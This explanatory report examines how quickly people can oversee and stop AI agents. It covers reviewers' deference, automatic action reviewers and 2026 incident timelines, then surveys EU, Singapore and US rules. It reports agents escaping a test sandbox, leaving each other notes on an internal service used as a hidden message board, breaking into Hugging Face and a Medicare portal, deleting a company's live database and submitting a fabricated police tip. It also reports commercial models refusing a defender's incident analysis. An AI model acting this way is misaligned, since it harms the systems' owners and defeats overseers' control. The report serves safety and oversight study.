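The analysts had 65 minutes for five decisions, or 13 minutes per decision, though they spent much of that running the analysis. This is far longer than the 20 seconds per target that an Israeli officer described. The trial didn't vary the time available, so analysts given two hours might have decided more independently. But the way people deferred suggests that the order of events mattered more than the amount of time.

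On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. This probably led to anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they hear and adjust it too little. KIberblick reports that on 39% of decisions, participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Extra time doesn't help people who don't know there is a question to consider. Even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

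Expertise didn't reliably protect approvers from error, and older research found similar results. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which experienced estate agents valued homes after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced them as much as they influenced undergraduates, but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it. In another study, the six most skilled of 50 mammogram readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when software marked suspicious areas.

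A reviewer with more time can use it to find better reasons for the answer she has already accepted, much as the crew of the Vincennes read each new report as a sign of attack. Changing how she uses the time seems more promising. She could write down her own view before seeing the agent's, or the agent could give the best argument for each option. A review that looks only for errors would miss the problem, since none of the analysts' choices was wrong.

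Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-written summary, describes two studies that showed users the choices an agent had made without asking. People deferred less and considered more alternatives, but they needed more time or mental effort. Neither study involved real stakes. For one of the studies, Google DeepMind also interviewed 12 people. Ten said they watched agents to catch errors, and 11 said they drifted away to do something else.

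### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

The fall from 17% to 5% happened within a single session. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervision also does lasting damage, or as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument builds on Bainbridge's and adds a feedback loop through the way companies train AI:

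1. The agent takes over the work, so the person gets less practice at it and loses track of the details.
2. She begins to judge requests by quick signs, such as whether the explanation sounds confident.
3. The developer counts her approval as a success and uses it to train or evaluate the agent.
4. The agent becomes better at producing work that people approve, which need not be better work, and its mistakes get harder to see.

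The evidence cited for the second step is quite direct. In one study, experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They became distant from the code they had to review and struggled to fix even simple faults.

The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite a study that recorded reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people could simply have been making less effort at the time, and writing an essay is not the same as supervising an agent. The three authors also rely on developers' own accounts of boredom and on studies of other kinds of automation. Their position paper has no experiment, and they call the full feedback loop a potential one. To test it, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months and measure how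 well they catch errors without help.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi respond to the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. They also doubt that people have time to adapt when agents change so quickly. Both replies are reasonable, but neither establishes how large the effect is. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt their agents more often than newcomers do, which could be a sign of adaptation.

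Several of the proposed remedies don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. A firm can rotate people between supervising an agent and doing the same work by hand. It can assign approval to someone who doesn't benefit when the work is approved. It can also plant known errors in the agent's requests and count how many the reviewer catches, which is essentially what Anthropic did with its testers.

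By planting errors, a firm could measure the equivalent of the 13.6% figure for its own staff and work. Planted errors might also help reviewers stay alert, since people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that this is also workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the scores to judge employees. Staff who know their rejections count could start refusing harmless requests just to look vigilant.

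### Three questions in 10,000 actions

If people review badly when they face hundreds of requests, another AI system can review most of them instead. OpenAI released such a reviewer, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands but can't reach the network. When it needed to do something outside the sandbox, it used to ask the user for approval. With Auto-review, a separate agent approves or refuses the request based on what the user wanted and how much harm the action could do. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits of the sandbox stay the same.

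Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7.
- After 4 of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue.
- After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

720 requests at 10 seconds each would take a person two hours. In the same time, she could give each of the three remaining questions 40 minutes. One person can run many more agents because each needs so little of her attention.

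OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and says the proportions depend on the work and the sandbox. The snapshot doesn't show whether the 713 approvals were right. Suppose eight of the 10,000 actions were dangerous and all eight reached the reviewer. If it caught 90%, it would let about one through, while a person who caught 13.6% would let through about seven. At ten actions a minute, an agent takes under 17 hours to complete 10,000 actions, so even with a 90% catch rate, a dangerous action would go through roughly once a day.

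The 90% comes from one of several tests of automatic reviewers, and they vary in how realistic they are.

| Test | Reviewer | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded its instructions | Anthropic's classifier, March 2026 | 83% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic's classifier, March 2026 | 94% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a UK safety company | Anthropic's classifier after improvements | 93% |
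| Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | OpenAI's Auto-review | 90% |

The lowest miss rate comes from the only real cases. There were just 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because it contains only those that an employee had refused or that came to light later.

An automatic reviewer does have advantages that a person can't match. Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat however long the session lasted, and it can block an action without waiting for a person to respond. When developers find a weakness, they can correct it for every user at once. After Anthropic improved its classifier, the share of Apollo's attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

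### What the second AI doesn't know

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had permitted the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might decide to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier would treat the request as consent without checking whether it covered such a drastic action. Anthropic tried to fix this with better instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

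Users know what they meant by an instruction. If the bookkeeper tells her agent to "deal with" an overdue invoice, she knows whether she wanted it to pay the bill or dispute it, while a reviewer who sees only her instruction has to guess. Anthropic's testers lacked this advantage because the project wasn't theirs. This is the best reason to think that people are more useful reviewers than the trial suggests, at least when it is clear from the request what is about to happen.

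A second AI may also share the agent's blind spots. In both products, a model from the same company reviews the agent's work. Anthropic's classifier ran on a Claude model in March, and OpenAI's reviewer ran on a version of GPT-5.4. If the agent mistakes a real database for a test copy, a closely related model could easily do the same. Neither company reports how often the agent and the reviewer make the same mistake, which may matter more than the reviewer's overall catch rate.

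Even so, Trębacz and colleagues give a good reason for separating the reviewer from the main agent. The main agent's job is to finish the task, so it has an incentive to treat a refusal as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. They also warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security or defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Separating the reviewer from the agent helps much less with judgement calls, because a reviewer that leans the same way as the agent has no reason to object. The analysts' agent made the same choices in 91% of runs when left alone. IT之家 reports that the trial's researchers warn of false consensus if many teams use one model. Fifty analysts working by hand would have disagreed with each other, and their employer would have seen from this that the answer was uncertain.

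Passing approvals to software also changes who decides. A person who approves a payment accepts some responsibility for it and can consider things no policy mentions, such as a supplier who is about to go bankrupt. A classifier applies a policy that somebody wrote earlier. Nothing of value is lost when the software approves a command that fetches a web page, but people affected by a decision to dismiss an employee or refuse a loan may reasonably want a person to have considered it, even if that person makes more errors than the software.

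Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. To do that well, reviewers will need something better than the one-line prompt that Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the time. Showing them a plan is probably better, since users reject plans 39% of the time.

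## How late did people step in when agents went wrong?

Agents took harmful actions on real systems in 2026, outside trials like Anthropic's. Some of the companies involved published dates and times that show how long people took to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent.

Four cases have enough detail to compare. In the largest, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. A coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for running car rental businesses. Another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder.

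| Case | First harmful action | First warning | First human decision | Effective stop | Actions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Late May, then an alert on 27 June | 27 June: let the test continue | About 13 July at Hugging Face; from 19 July at OpenAI | Over 17,000 |
| PocketOS | Late April | The deletion itself | After the deletion | None; it was over in nine seconds | 1 |
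| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | By 10 September: tell the agency | None; OpenAI found it afterwards | Not published |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | By 7 October: tell the police | None; Anthropic found it afterwards | 1 false tip |

The Hugging Face row starts when agents first got private information out of one of the company's servers. In May, agents in separate experiments had already used leaked logins belonging to Hugging Face's users. The Hugging Face case is the only one of the four in which people had a warning before the main damage.

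### The warnings OpenAI had

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. They ran without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's products, in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some may have been impossible. Agents looked for the answers elsewhere and left each other notes in an internal service that supplies software packages, using it as a message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among those 198.

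OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

1. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
2. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
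3. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the package service. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it, and took it offline.
4. On 7 July the cybersecurity tests resumed with a repaired service. Just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents were on the internet again.
5. From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, took login credentials and downloaded private code.
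6. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent system had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.
7. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's own systems.
8. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in.

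OpenAI learned from that last conversation that its own agents were responsible, as Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that well before OpenAI noticed the threat, Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it.

### Was it too fast for people?

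Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack log. On 9 July, agents took over an outside computer that they later used as a base. If the events cover the four and a half days from then until 13 July, the agents averaged about 157 actions an hour, or fewer than three a minute. If the events all fall within the roughly 44 hours between the first leak from Hugging Face's servers and the last large download in OpenAI's timeline, the average is roughly 380 an hour, or six a minute. Even at the higher rate, the agents took fewer actions in an hour than Knight Capital's system made trades in a second.

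One correct judgement on any of those days would have been enough to get the test switched off, so nobody needed to judge every action. Someone reading every action would have had an average of 23 seconds for each at the lower rate and 9 seconds at the higher, with less time during the faster bursts that must sometimes have occurred.

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the first leak from Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the runs about 22 days after the alert, which gives a time margin of roughly 0.6. The operator in the Tempe crash had about the same margin, but over seconds rather than weeks.

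These warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so one probing a network doesn't look very unusual. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff were handling. If there were hundreds, letting this run continue was less careless than it now looks.

OpenAI staff investigated the alert, found the message board, saw that agents were using the package service to reach other parts of the network, and decided that this was acceptable. More than a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or why it mattered, so they lacked the most important fact when the tests restarted.

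On 5 and 6 July, responders also treated the problem as a flaw in the package service. They fixed it, reported it to the software's maker and let the tests resume. But the same kind of agents, with the same unsolved tasks, were still looking for a way out, and they found another within about a day. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse the log of the attack, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The company doesn't say how long the refusals delayed it, but it now advises others to have such a model ready before they need one. The break-in also happened over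 a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The final alert at OpenAI came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the ExploitGym test runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. In that time, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys, took control of a server and created an administrator account. At 17:34 they solved one of the test's tasks by the intended method.

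In the first hours of 20 July, after stopping the runs, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the package service that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July, but it then found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July. The company doesn't say how much of the five and a half hours went to understanding the problem, deciding to stop the runs and stopping them. But it is now building tools to find and halt tests across the whole company, which suggests that carrying out a decision to stop was also slow.

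OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show that an alert is a false alarm within 30 minutes of being notified. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes after a monitor picks up worrying behaviour. On 27 June the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. Under the new rule, staff would have been expected to pause it, because they could hardly have called the message board a false alarm once they had found it.

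At the average rates above, a pause within an hour would limit exposure to between 157 and 380 actions. On 19 July, such a pause would have come about 100 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets. These times are goals, and OpenAI has not yet reported any results. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert, which would matter most at night and at weekends.

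OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also says that, in preliminary tests, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, and catching a known attack is easier than catching a new one. An earlier alert would also have needed a better response than the one on 27 June.

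### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and PocketOS had given it access to the live system, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) attributes the deletion to a single command and reports 30 hours of disruption for the company and its customers.

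Most of what outsiders know comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and some comes from the agent's explanation afterwards, which isn't reliable evidence of why it acted. The accounts differ on the damage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, mentions significant data loss, while techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* (2026) says the company eventually recovered the data.

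Nine seconds is more than three times the average take-over time in the driving studies. But those drivers got an alert before the danger arrived, while at PocketOS the first sign of trouble was the harmful command itself. Even if someone could have interrupted the deletion halfway, they would first have had to notice the command, realise that it affected the live database and find a way to cancel it.

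A person approving each command could have stopped this one beforehand, but most of Anthropic's testers let dangerous commands through.

Permissions and backups would have been more dependable. The agent tried to fix a problem with its login credentials by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found. The token had wider powers than the company realised, and one that worked only on test data would have blocked the command. The recent backups were in the same volume as the live data, so the command removed both. A copy kept somewhere else would probably have shortened the 30 hours. A hosting company could also keep deleted data for a few days before erasing it, so that customers have time to reverse a mistake like this one, which took the agent nine seconds.

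### Slow to notice, then slow to tell

Late on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited destructive submissions but did not rule out sending forms.

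Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). It took 72 days to detect the problem and another 9 to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

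The police hadn't noticed the tip either. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says that the police website's records had it marked as spam and that no investigator ever received it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair, but a spam filter stopped this tip, not staff at either organisation. If a detective had read it, the time to prevent harm would have run out when the police started to act on it, probably long before 28 September.

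In the Medicare case, telling people took up more of the delay. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a portal run by another, Services Australia, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament:

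- OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened on 19 June. It came to light in a review of billions of past agent runs.
- OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days later.
- The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw it about 35 hours later.
- The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

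Detection took up to about two-thirds of the 83 days between the breach and the email, compared with almost nine-tenths of the 81 days in the Philadelphia case. More frequent log checks would shorten detection but not the rest of the delay, which depends on somebody deciding to tell the people affected and knowing whom to contact.

Telling the owner of an affected system can be part of stopping the harm. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a weakness, which had presumably been there since at least June. OpenAI could keep its own agents away, but only Services Australia could repair the portal. For at least 29 days, OpenAI had a record of a weakness in a government server that the agency didn't know about, and someone else could have found it in that time.

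OpenAI may have wanted to check the facts before alarming a government, and it had an enormous number of runs to review, but it could still have sent a short provisional warning. The consequences appear to have been limited. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

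### Which step failed?

At OpenAI, people failed at the understanding step. Signs reached them in May, in June and again on 5 July, but they didn't see how serious the signs were, so they made the wrong decision. They interpreted an attack as part of a test, which was the reverse of the mistake aboard the Vincennes.

In the Philadelphia and Medicare cases, the evidence was in the companies' logs, but nobody saw it for weeks. The agents may have run for only minutes, yet their unsupervised duration was effectively 72 days in the Philadelphia case and up to 54 days in the Medicare case, because there was no earlier checkpoint at which a person saw what they had done. At PocketOS, there was no time for any of the steps once the agent had sent its command. The failure was in the permissions and backups that people had set up beforehand.

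A faster stop button would have clearly helped only on 19 July, and by a few hours at most. The agents' speed explains little of the delay. PocketOS's agent was too fast for anyone to stop, but the two cases that took longest to discover involved a single form and a visit to one portal. In the slower cases, staff would have benefited more from a rule that made them pause when unsure and from checking the logs promptly.

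### The incidents nobody publishes

Four cases can't show how late people usually step in. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, but only ones that somebody noticed and made public. A developer who stops an agent after 30 seconds rarely writes a report, so published cases probably make people look slower than they normally are, though counting incidents that nobody has found yet would make them look slower still.

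Anthropic's searches of its own records suggest how easily incidents escape notice. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while preparing files for METR, and found a fourth incident from January that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

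Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out and found no other case as serious. The result is reassuring, but it depends on the scan selecting the right transcripts and on a Claude model recognising misbehaviour by other Claude models.

All four cases in the table involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic. This may be partly because both companies have searched their records and published what they found, so other companies' shorter lists of incidents aren't good evidence that their agents behave better.

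## Do today's AI rules say how quickly a person must be able to intervene?

The main AI rules in the EU, Singapore and the US require or recommend that people be able to intervene, but they almost never set a time limit. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set its own 30-minute goal for staff to either show that an alert is false or pause the activity.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty, but its Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery (Annex I). The rest are used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, credit assessment or policing (Annex III). The bookkeeper's invoice agent and the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database would probably fall outside both groups.

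The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* has five paragraphs, and none sets a response time, an interval between checks or a number of actions.

Paragraph 1 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". For an agent that runs overnight, that period includes the night. But the paragraph only requires the design to make oversight possible, so it doesn't require anyone to be awake.

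Paragraph 2 requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Oversight does neither if the harm comes all at once and the stop always comes afterwards. A court could therefore decide that oversight with a time margin below 1 isn't effective, but a firm can't tell in advance what margin the court would accept.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Speed isn't on the list, although it affects risk. The provider, which develops the system, can build these measures in or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

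Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The list matches the steps of an intervention quite well:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Step | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system and detect anomalies | Notice | How soon a sign must reach her |
| Know the system's limits and interpret its output | Understand | How long this may take |
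| Stay aware of over-reliance on the output | Understand and decide | How many decisions she may face in an hour |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Decide | How long the output must stay reversible |
| Stop the system, which must halt in a safe state | Take effect | How long the halt may take |

The measure in the last row could still involve a long delay. If an agent takes ten actions a minute and needs five minutes to reach a safe state, it can take 50 more actions after the overseer presses the button. The measure in the third row relies on awareness, which is a weak protection. In Anthropic's trial, most analysts repeated the agent's arguments and few mentioned the agent.

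The only number is in paragraph 5, which requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a biometric identification before a deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. It does not set how long each person must spend on the check.

The Act sets no deadline for an overseer to stop a harm, but it does set deadlines for reporting one. Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

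### When it applies, and to whom

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date of the rules for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. High-risk systems in regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions already cover agents, but the Commission's thinking about them is "only preliminary". In May the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, but datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that they don't explain how to meet the requirements. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't remove a system's high-risk status, so an employer can't avoid the rules by having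 a manager approve each rejection that a hiring system recommends.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) see a gap between designing oversight and carrying it out. They find it unclear whether deployers must put in place the oversight measures that the provider specified, although deployers must assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if it becomes a risk.

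Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. If the instructions state that someone must be able to stop the system within 30 seconds, a deployer who ignores this would have a weak defence. The first binding response times for AI systems could therefore come from providers' instructions. However, a provider that wants to sell its product has little reason to set a demanding time limit.

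### A draft standard with a clause on reaction time

Providers that follow an official European standard can presume that they meet the matching part of the Act. The draft standard on human oversight was open for public comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026. Its table of contents, given in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards body DIN, includes clauses called "Reaction timeframe" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Other clauses cover overload, tests for over-reliance and the move to a safe state.

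The clause on reaction time directly follows one on identifying risk scenarios, which suggests that a provider would work out a time for each scenario. The standard is unlikely to set one time for every system, because it isn't specific to any sector, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The clause titles alone don't confirm this, and the wording may still change.

The clause may not change much before the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the consultation goes well, with comments held over for the next version. If that happens here, a September objection that the clause was too vague would not be considered until the second edition. Gardhouse and colleagues add that most of the committee's members come from industry.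 The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission in November to make the process more open.

Even a precise time limit would need a test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists and experiments with real overseers. Checklists take few resources but may be ineffective, while experiments take more and their results depend on the setting. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but only a drill can show whether somebody presses it in time, and the firm would need to repeat the drill when the system or the staff change.

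### Will the stop button work on an agent?

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the powers in Article 14 will work on agents. They argue that the article naively assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing it is feasible. Agents can act at superhuman speed and start subagents that interact with each other, and people often don't understand why an agent did something. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody foresaw those events. A rollback needs a safe earlier state, which may not exist after an irreversible action. They also note that oversight costs money and reduces the autonomy that makes agents worth buying.

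The incidents of 2026 support part of this argument. At PocketOS, a stop button would have been too slow and no quick rollback was available. But OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face once its staff decided to. The point about foreseeing events applies to automatic switches but much less to manual ones. One of the few advantages a person has over an automatic switch is that she can act for a reason nobody thought of beforehand.

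One reply is that the law requires effective oversight, and approving every step is only one way to provide it. The text supports this, since lawmakers required human confirmation before action only for biometric identification, though they could have extended the requirement to other cases.

People who expect to work under the Act disagree about how much evidence of oversight it will require. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a forum the Commission hosts, argues that a firm has to prove oversight for each tool call, because actions that look innocent individually can add up to a serious loss. In a comment under *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Remy Wehrung expects firms to use AI monitors that record each opportunity to intervene and check whether the legal conditions were met. The two ideas are compatible, since software can log every action without a person approving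 any of them. However, a log showing that a person could have intervened doesn't establish whether they would have understood the problem in time.

Reversibility may get more weight in future EU policy. On 16 November the Commission's science and ethics advisers called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards where a system is high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). Article 14 mentions risk and autonomy but leaves reversibility to the general assessment of risk.

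### Singapore's checks depend on the action

Singapore's 2026 framework, from its regulator IMDA, is voluntary but covers any AI agent, including the bookkeeper's. It recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. In a case study of the open-source agent OpenClaw, IMDA adds that the kill switch should run on a separate system that the agent can't tamper with. This is sensible because OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts for themselves.

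Principle 10 of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, advice from an international group of AI safety experts, adds an action's sensitivity to risk and reversibility as grounds for a human decision. It also lets approval requirements loosen as an agent proves reliable. Principle 8 covers interruption, which ranges from slowing the agent down to pausing it, isolating it and shutting it off. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is also responsible for reversing the agent's effects.

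Neither document sets a time limit for intervening or an interval between human checks, and the Consensus doesn't specify how long a clean record must be before approvals loosen. The length matters because a short clean record is compatible with frequent errors. If an agent makes no errors in n actions, its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence, assuming that the rate is constant and errors are independent. An agent that takes ten actions a minute completes 1,000 in under two hours. After a clean record over those 1,000 actions, it could still have an error rate of 0.3%, or one error every 33 minutes.

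That calculation assumes somebody would have noticed every error. If reviewers catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the same clean record is compatible with an error rate of about 2.2%, or one error every four and a half minutes. A firm that loosens approvals because its reviewers found nothing may be doing so only because they were too tired to notice errors. The count should also restart when there is a new model or tool, since the old record is for a different system.

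### US rules on stopping and reporting

The US appears to have no general equivalent of Article 14. A White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, gave federal agencies until April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. These include suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends having ways to deactivate a system that does not work as intended and making people responsible for doing so. Neither document sets a response time.

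In early 2026, NIST also collected views on the security of agents. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, and Anthropic and Perplexity warned about approval fatigue. All three companies sell agents and would benefit from fewer mandatory approvals, but the evidence on how people handle permission prompts supports their position.

California's privacy regulator has gone further than most in defining human involvement in a decision. Under its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, a person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions exclude someone who approves by reflex, but the rules don't set a minimum time per case.

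State laws on the most advanced models set deadlines for reporting incidents, not for intervening. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach, which is longer than any of these limits. But California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a similar breach of an American agency might not count.

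### Which rules contain a number?

Rules for narrower kinds of machine do set times in seconds. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane. When such a car signals the driver to take over and she doesn't respond, it must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. That is nearly four times the average take-over time in the driving studies. Regulators could choose a figure because every car under the rule hands over the same task, whereas Article 14 covers both hiring systems and power grids.

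| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Two people to confirm a biometric match | Response time, interval and number of actions |
| Draft European oversight standard | Nothing final; has a clause on reaction time | Probably the time for each risk scenario |
| EU rule on algorithmic trading | An alert within five seconds | How fast staff respond |
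| UN Regulation 157 on automated driving | Normally at least 10 seconds for the driver | What the driver does after taking over |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | No number | Time to decide and length of operation |
| Singapore's framework for agents (voluntary) | Kinds of action that need approval | Response time and interval |
| Singapore Consensus, Principle 10 (advice) | No number | When to check and when to loosen approvals |
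| US memorandum M-25-21 (federal agencies) | No number | What counts as suitable oversight |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 24 hours to 15 days to report an incident | How fast anyone stops the system |

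## How could oversight requirements be tiered by speed?

US railways must check a driver's alertness more often as the train goes faster. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires an alerter in locomotives that lead trains at more than 25 mph. The alerter sounds an alarm at intervals unless the driver has shown she is alert, and applies the brakes if she doesn't respond. The interval in seconds is 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, give or take 10 seconds, so it is about 80 seconds at 30 mph and 40 seconds at 60 mph.

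At either speed, the train covers two-thirds of a mile between checks, so the rule in effect fixes the distance between checks and adjusts the time. A similar rule for an AI agent might allow 300 actions between checks, which would take 30 minutes at 10 actions a minute and 3 minutes at 100.

The driver also resets the timer whenever she moves the throttle or sounds the horn, so the alarm rarely interrupts someone who is busy driving. But resetting the timer doesn't show that she has understood the last signal. An agent's overseer could likewise press a button every few minutes without reading anything.

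### Tiers by risk and reversibility

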